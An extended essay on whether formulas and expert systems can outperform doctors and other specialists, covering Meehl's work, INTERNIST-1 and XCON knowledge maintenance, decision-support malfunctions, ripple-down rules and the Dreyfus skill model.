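These were mostly formulas, and a formula's weights usually come from records of past cases. An expert system's rules come from specialists, whom the formulas outperformed. Grove and Meehl's definition of mechanical prediction covers such a program, but the best results came from weighted sums. Whether expert rules share the advantage depends on why formulas predict better.

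One reason a rule-based system can outperform an expert is consistency. Suppose a doctor judges the same cases twice, a month apart, and the two sets of judgements correlate only 0.6. If the differences are random, his judgements will correlate with the true outcomes only √0.6, or about 0.77, times as strongly as they would if he applied his approach consistently. An approach that could reach a correlation of 0.50 would reach only about 0.39. Writing his approach down as rules and applying them identically every time would restore the correlation to 0.50 without adding any medical knowledge.

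The other reason is that weights calculated from records can be better than weights based on memory. Rules taken from experts would lack that part of the advantage. It is unclear how much this matters, since Grove and Meehl cite work in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, did remarkably well.

A 1941 study by Wittman suggests that weights chosen by judgement can be good enough. She built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, weighting the items by judgement based on earlier studies. Calculated from the published percentages, the scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The psychiatrists probably had an advantage, since the predictions and the later assessments of the results were both made at staff meetings. Grove and Meehl conclude that a formal procedure built from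 the pooled opinions of a clinic's own experts would almost certainly do as well as those experts, and probably somewhat better.

*Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review for the US Navy, covered 58 diagnostic programs. In one study, by Leaper and colleagues, a program was right in 91.1% of cases when its figures came from patient records, but in 82.2% when the same method used doctors' estimates. Another team found a drop from 84% to below 70%. A third found that estimates worked as well as records and took less time and money to collect. It seems likely that expert rules keep the gain from consistency but are often somewhat less accurate than a formula fitted to good records.

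Accuracy depended more on the choice of diseases than on the choice of method. Programs using Bayes' theorem, which calculates how probable a disease is given the patient's symptoms, were correct in 57% to 100% of cases across different medical problems. Only two of the systems that Rogers and colleagues reviewed covered a wide range of diseases. So the claim that programs may diagnose better than doctors has to be judged separately for each medical problem, and MYCIN's narrow lead on ten cases of meningitis is very little evidence about the rest of medicine.

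### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a hypothetical case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg.

The fact is too rare for the equation to include, easy to verify, and almost enough to settle the question. Similarly, in medicine, a program might calculate that a patient's pain and fever probably mean appendicitis, while the surgeon can see from an old scar and the patient's records that the patient no longer has an appendix.

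Most reasons for disagreeing with a formula are far from conclusive. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in ten of the 100. If the doctor picks those ten no better than at random, overruling replaces about eight right answers with wrong ones and corrects about two errors, so overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%. Overruling helps only if the doctor is right in more than half of the disagreements.

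A study in Meehl's book suggests that people often predict less accurately than a simple equation. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins that were not significant. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation alone, although this result was of borderline significance. Seeing the equation's predictions did bring the weakest counsellors up to the level of the good ones.

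The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from this kind of research that experts making high-stakes judgements should sometimes hand their cases over to a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out. The broken-leg case is a good reason not to go quite that far, because someone has to be in a position to notice the leg and know enough to see that it matters. But it justifies only rare overrides based on plain facts, which is much less authority than most doctors would want to keep.

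### Miller's reply

Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, answered Mazoué in the same year with *Why the Standard View Is Standard*. He had little reason to dispute that doctors make mistakes, but he disagreed with the rest of Mazoué's argument. His later history of the INTERNIST-1 project treats diagnosis as a continuing challenge for clinicians and cites work that calls diagnostic error the "next frontier for patient safety".

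Miller mainly objects to the idea that collecting information and making a diagnosis are separate. In a passage that Miller repeats in his history, diagnosis involves "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story", including how the illness has affected the patient's life and what the patient makes of it. The illness also changes while the doctor is investigating it. The doctor's next question depends on what he already suspects. A doctor who suspects malaria will ask about travel, for example, but one who doesn't may never learn that the patient has travelled. A program would therefore base its diagnosis on information that is partly the product of a doctor's diagnosis.

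This is a good objection to Mazoué's premise as he put it, but it proves less than Miller needed. MYCIN, for example, generated its own questions from its rules. So a program can choose some of the questions as well as reach the conclusion, leaving a person to observe and report.

Evidence also suggests that observing and drawing conclusions take different abilities. In one study in Meehl's book, trained readers of social casework files rated several fairly complex factors from a client's first interview. A crude index that added up their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the readers didn't agree with one another. This result supports employing these readers to rate the factors, but not to combine the ratings into a prediction.

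Miller also held that good diagnosis requires a broad knowledge of people. A doctor may notice that a patient is playing down his drinking, or is too frightened to mention a lump. Grove and Meehl partially answer this by pointing out that a formula can include a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" or "uncooperative". But someone with that knowledge of people must still see the patient. The step from recorded findings to a conclusion can therefore be separated from the rest of the work, but unskilled staff could not do everything that comes before it.

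Miller was right that the performance of programs in 1990 did not justify the claim that more reliable programs could now replace people. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had observed that few programs, if any, were actively serving as consultants to physicians. But this objection could stop applying as programs improve. Goodman and Cushman (2014), in a textbook chapter written with Miller, defend the standard view but concede that people may not always be better at these tasks and that researchers must keep testing whether they are.

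The same chapter measures a program's success by whether clinicians perform better with it than without it. That is a sensible test for an adviser, but it can't settle the dispute with Mazoué. A program that did better alone than doctors did with or without it would count, at most, as a successful aid. Deciding whether to replace the doctor requires testing the program on its own.

Miller and his co-authors give two further reasons for keeping the clinician in charge. Clinicians know the patient's situation and can judge with compassion, and the state licenses clinicians, not programs. Legislators could change the licensing law if they had good reason to. The first reason is stronger, but it applies mostly to deciding what to do after a diagnosis. A doctor's compassion has no bearing on whether a patient has cancer, but the decision to operate on an 88-year-old may depend a good deal on what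 the patient wants.

*The ethics of shared medical decision making without computational support* (2021) divides the work similarly. The patient supplies preferences, the physician supplies medical knowledge, and a program combines the two. According to the paper, ethical physicians should neither decide alone nor push the whole decision onto the patient. The program would do much of the combining that Mazoué wanted it to do, but a physician would stay involved.

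A compromise of this sort still leaves cases where the two methods disagree. Grove and Meehl imagine an equation that predicts an applicant will do well at dental school and a dean's committee that predicts from the same facts that he will do badly. The school cannot both admit and reject him. If its records show that the equation is usually right in such cases, following the committee means accepting more mistakes. In a 1986 paper, Meehl argued on ethical grounds that it was not good practice to use a less accurate method and charge the patient or taxpayer ten times as much for it, however much warmer it felt to the person making the prediction.

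I would add only one condition to Mazoué's ethical premise, and it concerns the word "better".

In the Burgess study, the psychiatrists were better at predicting success and the count was better at predicting failure, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to release a man who reoffends or to hold one who would not have. Rogers and colleagues cite an observation that most diagnostic programs treat all misdiagnoses as equally serious. A program that makes fewer errors could still do more harm, and nobody would then have a duty to defer to it.

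### Tired doctors, and places with no doctor

Advocates of diagnostic programs often point out that a program does not get tired. It applies the same rules at four in the morning as at noon, and it retains its information about a rare disease even if the last case was two years ago. Rogers and colleagues list exact storage and recall among the computer's main advantages, and contrast them with the limits of human short-term memory. People are less consistent, as the specialists who judged MYCIN showed.

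However, applying rules consistently helps only if the rules are right. A mistaken rule gives the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses the program, while a doctor with a mistaken habit harms only his own patients, and a colleague may notice. Even correct rules can give a wrong answer if a tired nurse types in the wrong temperature.

The argument from scarcity only requires the program to improve on what the person available would do alone, not to beat a doctor. Rogers and colleagues were writing for the Navy, whose submarines carried a hospital corpsman but no physician. The corpsman was responsible for every medical problem on board, but he rarely saw serious disease because the crew were young and healthy.

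Under Goodman and Cushman's version of the standard view, diagnostic programs may be used only where a knowledgeable clinician can immediately override bad advice. Taken literally, that would bar the program from the submarine, where it is needed most. This seems too strict if trials show that corpsmen make better decisions with the program.

Corpsmen would need to collect the findings in those trials, though. A program's score with findings collected by doctors is a poor guide to its score with findings collected by someone who has seldom examined a seriously ill patient. The crew also differ from hospital patients. Suppose certain symptoms are ten times as likely in people with a serious disease as in people without it. If 20% of the hospital patients who are examined have the disease, a patient with those symptoms has about a 71% chance of having it. If only 2% of the sailors who are examined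 have it, a sailor with the same symptoms has about a 17% chance. A program that used the hospital's figures at sea would recommend far too many evacuations.

### A pilot and a surgeon

Mazoué wrote about diagnosis, where somebody can write down the findings and pass them on. Much the same is often true when a surgeon is deciding whether to operate. Patients may object that statistics about other people don't apply to them as individuals. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone facing an operation would want to know how often it works and how many people die of it, and would be unhappy with a doctor who refused to say because every patient is unique. They accept that it is hard to decide which group of past patients to use for comparison, but a surgeon relying on experience has the same difficulty.

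Once the operation starts, the separation mostly disappears. The surgeon learns how firmly tissue is stuck by pulling on it, and each cut changes what there is to see, so there is no finished set of findings to give to a program. The studies of clinical and statistical prediction compared forecasts about health and behaviour, so they provide no evidence about how well a program would make these decisions. Grove and Meehl's aviation example, for instance, is about predicting who will succeed in military pilot training.

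Sensing is easier to separate from judgement in flying than in medicine, because instruments already turn much of the situation into numbers. Some judgements can also be made in advance. Before take-off, the crew calculate a speed above which they will no longer try to stop on the runway if an engine fails, because a person would have too little time to weigh the decision during the take-off. Under the usual procedure, a pilot may still stop above that speed if the aircraft appears unable to fly, an exception much like Meehl's broken leg.

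Judging and acting are much harder to separate in flying than in diagnosis. When a pilot lowers the nose, the speed changes, and the pilot must make another decision within seconds. A doctor who receives a doubtful diagnosis from a program can often order another test before treating the patient, but a pilot near the ground may not have time to check a program's advice before acting on it. Letting a program make these decisions therefore means letting it fly the aircraft, at least under supervision. To be the better performer in Mazoué's sense, it would have to beat pilots at sensing, deciding and acting together, including after its own actions have made the situation worse.

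## Stored knowledge: what it holds, what it costs and how it ages

Before an expert system can diagnose a disease or configure a computer, somebody has to fill its knowledge base, which builders call knowledge acquisition. Usually a programmer runs a first set of rules on cases, and a specialist corrects the rules until the results look right.

Doyle (1984), in *Expert Systems Without Computers*, compares this to an apprenticeship. The master states his rules, the apprentice applies them to a test case and explains each step, and the master corrects whichever rule led to a mistake. A computer is useful as the apprentice because it has no common sense. A human novice may fill a gap in the rules without noticing it, but a program will blunder, which shows the specialist that something is missing. The work can go quickly if the specialist is well prepared. At a 1980 workshop, two experts had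 already documented their expertise thoroughly, and the teams built working prototypes from it in a couple of days.

A prototype is far from covering a whole branch of medicine, which is what the Pittsburgh group attempted with INTERNIST-1.

### How a disease got into INTERNIST-1

Jack Myers, the physician behind the program, was an excellent source. Miller reports that he had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library. His colleague Harry Pople first analysed how Myers reasoned aloud through difficult cases, and built a version that worked from the mechanisms of disease. They abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. For the next version, Myers relied on published research instead of his own memory. A finding could enter a disease's profile only if two separate groups had reported it in their own patients.

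Contributors were mostly senior medical students, residents and faculty members. Each profile went through these steps:

1. The contributor chose a disease that the knowledge base lacked, read the textbooks, and then read 50 to 250 journal articles. This usually took two to four weeks of full-time work.
2. The contributor listed the reported findings in the program's own vocabulary, which grew to about 5,000 terms, and consulted experts where the literature was inconsistent or incomplete.
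3. Each finding received two scores, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often it occurs in it. The draft had 85 findings on average, plus links to eight to ten related diseases.
4. The team reviewed the draft in a seminar led by Myers and compared it with the profiles of similar diseases. If the profile of one widespread infection included urinary findings and the profile of another did not, somebody went back to the library to find out why.
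5. Myers tested the profile on an invented textbook case, and later on difficult published cases. The team stored the cases, about 2,000 over two decades, and reran the textbook ones every two or three years to make sure that later changes had not spoiled anything.

The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, includes these lines:

| Finding | Evoking strength (0–5) | Frequency (1–5) |
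|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 |
| Liver biopsy: focal necrosis and inflammation | 2 | 5 |
| Liver biopsy: Mallory bodies | 3 | 3 |

Evoking strength is a score for how strongly a finding suggests a disease. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but fever scores 0 because it is too common to suggest any particular diagnosis. Mallory bodies, clumps of abnormal protein in liver cells, occur in only about half of these patients but score 3 because alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause.

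The frequency scores came from counting cases in the literature, but the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. So the knowledge base depended more on expert judgement than Myers's rule about published findings suggests. Still, the method seems to have been reproducible. When Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave clinicians at seven sites the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, the clinicians wrote very similar profiles.

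By about 2010, building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken some 50 person-years. The reading for 500 diseases, at two to four weeks per disease, would account for roughly 20 to 40 of those.

The profiles still left out timing and severity, the gaps that the 1982 test had exposed. In the mid-1980s Pople designed a successor that could represent both. But Myers found that the literature rarely described illnesses in that much detail, and that filling in the new profiles would be an enormous job. He said he had already put a person-decade into the knowledge base and did not have a person-century left. He and Miller then built QMR, which kept the simpler profiles.

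### Which facts go out of date

Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year, or one to three changes a year for a profile with 85 findings. If nobody updated the knowledge base for ten years, between 10% and 26% of it would be out of date. Results from newer kinds of test, such as genetic tests and scans, change fastest.

Knowledge about treatment ages much faster than knowledge about diagnosis. Miller estimates that the best treatments for a given condition have a half-life of a few years. If it is three years, only about 10% of a list of best treatments would still be current after ten. INTERNIST-1 could leave out treatment because its builders wanted only diagnoses, but MYCIN's purpose was to choose drugs. A program that replaced a doctor would need both kinds of knowledge, so its owners would have to pay for updates at the faster rate.

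Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that doctors first recognised after an outbreak in Philadelphia in 1976, shows how a new illness enters a knowledge base. At first, whoever wrote the profile had only isolated case reports to work from. By 1979 and 1980, researchers were publishing larger series of patients, which gave a more reliable picture, and Myers completely redid the profile in 1980. The program could not name the disease until it had a first profile, and it then relied on a provisional one for some years. Doctors had the same poor literature but could at least suspect that a group of patients had something new.

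Even with no new diseases to add, the team aimed to review the literature on each existing one every five to ten years. With 500 diseases, that means 50 to 100 reviews a year for as long as the program is in use. Paying for them is difficult, because research agencies tend to stop funding a system once it works and only needs upkeep. The Pittsburgh team turned to commercial sales of QMR in 1990, but sales eventually faltered, and the program was no longer on the market by the time Miller wrote his history.

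### XCON and its 6,200 rules

Industrial knowledge can go out of date even faster. XCON, which configured DEC's computer orders, had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980. Polit, who worked at DEC, describes in *R1 And Beyond* how the company learned to maintain it. The maintenance group were mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language the university had used. They needed about a year and a good deal of help to take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules. DEC later trained maintainers with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

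*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. The program still performed well enough, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language to make maintenance easier.

The difficulty came partly from how rules interact. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* argues that although each rule looks independent, its author must anticipate how it will interact with every other rule, and that new knowledge often interferes with old in unexpected ways. A program with 750 rules has about 280,000 pairs of rules, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but someone has to know which ones do. The article concludes that internal medicine may be too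 broad to capture in rules.

Some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program that kept nearly all product knowledge in one place and checked it for contradictions. This made upkeep much easier, but the language used to record the knowledge had to be very simple, with no way to express "not" and only a limited way to express "or". A check for contradictions also misses any wrong entry that doesn't conflict with another.

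DEC had good reason to pay for all this, given how much it believed XCON saved. It also designed the computers, so somebody in the company knew the right answer and when it had changed. A hospital lacks that advantage, because nobody notifies it when a journal article makes a disease profile obsolete.

### One error, repeated in every case

The main objection to relying on stored knowledge is that a program contains only what people have entered, so any error or omission affects every case that depends on it until somebody finds it. Doyle described the finished program as a journeyman of routine competence that cannot improve itself. He thought people were often happy to accept this limitation because they could make unlimited copies of the program.

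Hospitals provide good evidence of how such faults arise, because their electronic record systems contain many if-then rules that remind or warn doctors. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine malfunctions of these rules in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*. One rule was supposed to prompt doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not already receiving any. It identified existing treatment by checking for drugs on a list, which included varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a nasal spray containing varenicline for dry eyes. The hospital's drug database added the spray to the list automatically, because the list specified only the ingredient. The rule then counted smokers who used the spray as already receiving treatment, so their doctors received no prompt.

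The rule was correct when written, but it became wrong even though nobody had changed it. One author discovered the problem after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his organisation's lists.

Several organisations had a similar fault in rules that recommend beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease. Their lists of beta-blockers included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma. A heart patient who used the drops appeared to be taking a beta-blocker already, so the doctor received no recommendation.

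Somebody has to decide, drug by drug, whether a rule should treat eye drops, pills and injections as different drugs. One organisation's warnings about duplicate prescriptions always treated them as different, so doctors received no warning when they prescribed an injected blood thinner to a patient who was already taking one by mouth, a combination that is probably inappropriate.

Wright and colleagues traced three of the nine malfunctions through comments from users, and all three involved unwanted alerts. One system kept recommending blood tests for patients who were using cyclosporine only as eye drops, and a doctor overriding it wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" A missing alert doesn't annoy anybody, so that kind of malfunction can last much longer. If the program acted alone, no doctor would be there to complain about the unwanted alerts either.

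*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, dates the failure from 2009 to February 2013.

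The 2016 study also surveyed chief medical information officers, and 27 of the 29 who replied said their organisations had experienced malfunctions of this sort. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% blamed a software upgrade, the same share blamed changes to codes or data fields, and 41% reported that someone had accidentally switched a rule on or off. These figures don't show how often a given rule fails. In these examples the rules only advised, and a doctor who received no reminder could still order the right test or drug.

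### Finding and correcting the errors

Defenders of expert systems reply that people can inspect stored knowledge. After finding one bad list, a hospital can search for others like it, which it cannot do with its doctors' beliefs. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for any list that contains both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and one that acts only locally, because such lists are often wrong. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever a drug becomes available in a new form.

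A second reply, that one correction can fix the problem for every user, is true only when the users share a knowledge base. The organisations with the timolol fault had each built their own lists, so correcting one list did nothing for patients elsewhere. Shared profiles such as INTERNIST-1's are better in this respect, and the Pittsburgh team corrected them carefully. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, Myers performed what the team called an "autopsy on the system". He changed the profile only if published evidence supported the change, even if a different score would have produced the right answer. This probably kept the program from becoming good only at the test cases.

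Stored knowledge also doesn't fade and can outlast the people who supplied it. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes an account of an expert system at a fermentation plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. The system took over part of the job of an employee named Phil, freeing 40 hours of his time each month, and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. His colleagues called it "Phil in a box". Phil retired in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff. The program kept his knowledge, but probably fewer people remained who could tell when it was wrong. A rule can also fail while it is still stored, as the amiodarone rule did.

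Gaines thought that such successes were real but local, and that the large-scale transfer of expertise people had expected in the 1980s never happened. He gave several reasons, including that some skills are hard to put into words.

### Adding exceptions one case at a time

Ripple-down rules, a method Paul Compton devised, make an expert system much easier to maintain. The difficulty of maintaining rules had held back earlier attempts at programs that interpret laboratory results, so Edwards, Malor and colleagues (*Peirs*, 1993) used the method for one that a pathologist maintained.

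Suppose a program has a rule to recommend urgent treatment in its report if a patient's potassium is high. A pathologist reads one of these reports and sees that the blood sample was damaged, which can release potassium from the cells and give a falsely high result. She adds an exception to recommend a new sample instead if the sample is damaged. The program attaches the exception to the potassium rule and checks it only when that rule applies. All other reports stay the same, so she doesn't have to worry about thousands of other rules. If she later finds a case where the exception is wrong, she can attach an exception to that. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a knowledge base with five layers of rules and exceptions.

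The method has worked on a large scale. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2005) reports that one laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while interpreting six million cases. Specialists wrote these rules, about 550 a month, as a minor addition to their normal duties. XCON's maintainers needed special training and changed about 260 rules a month, although a rule for configuring a computer may be more complicated than one for commenting on a blood test.

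However, a ripple-down system improves only when somebody notices a wrong conclusion, because updates happen when the expert disagrees with the program (*Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*). Beamtree (2023), which sells a ripple-down product for laboratories, reports that 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories released 85.4% of 7.5 million reports without a manual check. This saves much work, but pathologists are unlikely to correct errors in reports they never see. The 85.4% figure also doesn't measure how many reports were right. A laboratory could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of the released reports.

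### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can now draft rules from guidelines and journal articles, which could cut the reading for each disease from weeks to hours. This would help most with coverage, since a small team could attempt far more diseases than Myers's students did.

The drafts still need checking, and the effort that takes depends on the error rate. If a model wrote profiles for 500 diseases with 85 findings each, and 2% of the entries were wrong, the knowledge base would contain 850 errors among 42,500 entries. A reviewer who didn't know which entries were wrong would have to compare all of them with the literature, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save. The review would take less time if the model could reliably mark its doubtful entries.

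Testing the rules on cases helps, but it may miss errors that a reader would catch. In *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, researchers turned five guidelines into rules for criticising doctors' prescriptions. The finished program passed every test on 202 clinical cases and 2,392 smaller test cases. The designers also converted most of the knowledge bases into decision trees, in which each path describes a type of patient and ends in a list of acceptable treatments. Reading the trees helped them find errors in the rules.

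When a knowledge base is updated, a reviewer may be able to concentrate on what has changed. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a design in which software compares each proposed entry with the existing ones and labels it new, unchanged, modified or conflicting. A person then verifies the entry before it is added. The system would keep old entries and mark them inactive, so that its operators could restore an earlier version if an update turned out to be wrong.

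## Skill that experts cannot state as rules

Myers could correct a disease profile, and a pathologist can add an exception to a ripple-down rule, because each of them can say what is wrong with the program's answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician who sat on the 1985 panel, argued that experts cannot do this for the part of their skill that makes them experts. Their argument runs as follows:

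1. People who learn a skill through instruction pass through five stages.
2. Rules govern only the early stages.
3. Experts recognise whole situations and respond to them directly, without applying rules.
4. An expert system can only apply rules.
5. An expert system can therefore become competent, but never expert.

In a 2005 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that rule-based expert systems cannot capture a doctor's expertise. If they are right, there is a limit to how well any expert system can perform, however many person-years go into its knowledge base.

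### Five stages of learning to fly

The model comes from research on training pilots. Dreyfus and Dreyfus set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report funded by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. They drew on interviews with pilots, flying manuals, a study of chess players and a musician's account of learning to improvise jazz. The stage names below come from Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), but the flying examples come from the 1980 report.

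1. **Novice.** The student pilot reads the instruments and moves the controls according to rules. The rules mention only things that a person with no flying experience can recognise, such as a number on a dial or the tilt of the horizon.
2. **Advanced beginner.** After enough examples, the pilot recognises patterns such as being too high on the approach or close to a stall, and knows guidelines for correcting them.
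3. **Competent.** The learner now notices too many things to deal with, so he chooses a plan and ignores whatever has no bearing on it. A trainee surgeon might decide, for instance, that the bleeding matters most for the moment. Nobody can give him a rule for choosing the right plan every time, and he feels responsible when he chooses badly.
4. **Proficient.** A pilot who is landing sees at once that his height and his angle to the runway matter and that the ground beyond the far end does not. If the approach goes badly enough, he may start to think of climbing away for another attempt, and then the ground beyond the runway matters a great deal. He still has to work out what to do.
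5. **Expert.** The pilot sees what to do as well as what matters. Pilots at this stage told the Dreyfuses that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. If they stopped to think about what they were doing, they flew worse.

The case against expert systems depends on Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of the novice to "a computer following a program". On this view, a programmer who asks a surgeon for rules will get the ones the surgeon learned as a student, and a program built from them will perform like a student.

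### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea that skill goes beyond instructions is older than the Dreyfuses' model. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An ability that its owner cannot fully put into words is usually called tacit skill. Polanyi had used cycling as an example in an earlier book. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

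The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian laboratory had already built. Designs had been published, but no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had personal contact with people who had built a working laser, though this did not guarantee success.

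The laser needed a short electrical lead, but at first nobody realised that the length mattered. The builders unknowingly passed on the right length to physicists who closely copied a working laser. Once physicists understood why the lead had to be short, they could state the requirement in a sentence.

An instruction may therefore be missing only because nobody has discovered it yet. The cyclist's rule is different because people can state it but cannot use it. A machine could use it if it measured its lean and speed quickly enough. Both examples help explain why asking an expert for rules may produce too few, but neither shows that a programmer could never write the skill down.

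### Do experts stop using rules?

The evidence for five stages is mostly skilled people's reports of their own experience. Dreyfus and Dreyfus admitted that this might seem less objective than experiments, but argued that experiments change how people behave. They cited research in which judges followed published guidelines on bail and sentencing in the laboratory, but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in court. This is a fair warning about laboratory studies, but it doesn't show that there are five stages.

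The list of stages has also changed. In 1980 it ended with mastery, a state of complete absorption in the task. By 2004 the list no longer included mastery but had a new stage, in which the learner chooses a plan. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restored mastery as a sixth stage. The argument against expert systems can still hold despite these changes, because it depends only on the claim that people move from following rules towards recognition as they gain skill.

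Rules seem to govern more than the early stages of learning a skill, at least in flying. Airline pilots with decades of experience still work through checklists. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions at work, says in Edge's *Insight* that he would not want to fly with pilots who had forgotten theirs. Excellent pilots follow checklists, though that may not be what makes them excellent.

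There is better evidence that experts recognise situations. Dreyfus describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The arithmetic presumably left little room for conscious analysis, so he must have relied largely on recognition. However, the experiment doesn't show how his brain found the moves, or how much better he would have played with time to think.

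The psychologist Fernand Gobet thinks the Dreyfus model underestimates analysis. He attributes expert play to stored patterns, which let a player recognise a position quickly and guide a selective search through possible moves (Rousse and Scapini, 2026, *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*). Gobet (2018) reads the Dreyfuses as denying that experts search or think analytically at all. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) accuse him of selective reading, and the 2005 paper does accept that experts deliberate when they have time. But Gobet's reading has some basis, because the 2004 version describes a normal expert who "does not even think".

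Klein has argued for retiring the five-stage model, and his own fieldwork gives one reason to consider it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, his 2009 paper with Kahneman, describes his research on the commanders of firefighting crews. A commander usually thought of only one course of action. He then imagined carrying it out, changed it if he foresaw a problem, and moved on to another option if he couldn't easily fix the problem. The first idea came to him much as it would to the Dreyfuses' expert, but checking it took deliberate thought. That checking was a normal part of the job, whereas the model mostly reserves deliberate problem-solving for unfamiliar situations.

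Experts may also follow rules without being aware of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded in 1980 that this could not be ruled out in principle, and relied instead on the lack of evidence for it. But an expert's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that the expert isn't using one, because people often cannot explain their own decisions accurately.

A study of nurses in intensive care for newborn babies shows how much more experts can explain when asked better questions. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests were positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When interviewers asked them about particular incidents, they described a range of signs. Kahneman and Klein report that some of these signs were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses from a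 different hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a widely used training programme.

A programmer could put those signs into a knowledge base, so at least part of the nurses' skill could be put into words. However, a list of signs leaves out how the nurses weighed one against another. The Dreyfuses could reply that the interviewers had collected material for advanced beginners. To settle this, researchers would need to test whether new nurses or a program could use the list to detect infections as early as the experienced nurses did.

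### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied people whose intuition was very good. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

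Burning buildings and sick babies meet the first condition because they usually give early signs of what is about to happen. Share prices don't, so experience does little for a stock picker. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

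The five-stage model has no obvious place for this doctor. He had years of experience and a ready intuition, and he kept turning out to be right. A hospital that copied his judgement into a program, whether by interviewing him or by training it on his records, would have copied his mistake too.

The two conditions can hold for one part of a job and fail for another. One review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists test pilots among professionals with real expertise, stockbrokers among those without it, and physicians in both groups. Surgeons find out within seconds if they cut an artery, but they may never find out if a patient would have recovered without the operation. Pilots get feedback on every landing but rarely have an engine fail outside a simulator. It therefore seems reasonable to trust surgeons' handling of tissue more than their intuition about whether to operate, and a program has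 a better chance of improving on that intuition.

### Reaching the same result by another method

Even if experts work by recognition, a program might match their results in some other way, which is probably the most serious gap in the Dreyfuses' argument. Stuart Dreyfus's advanced beginner changes gear by the sound of the engine, which, he argues, no list of features can adequately capture. But for decades, automatic gearboxes have changed gear well enough without using that sound, relying instead on measurements such as the car's speed and how far the driver has pressed the accelerator.

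In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula, a weighted sum of 11 test scores, to each clinician's judgements and compared the two on new cases. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The clinicians may well have seen each patient's profile as a whole, but the formulas did better because they were consistent.

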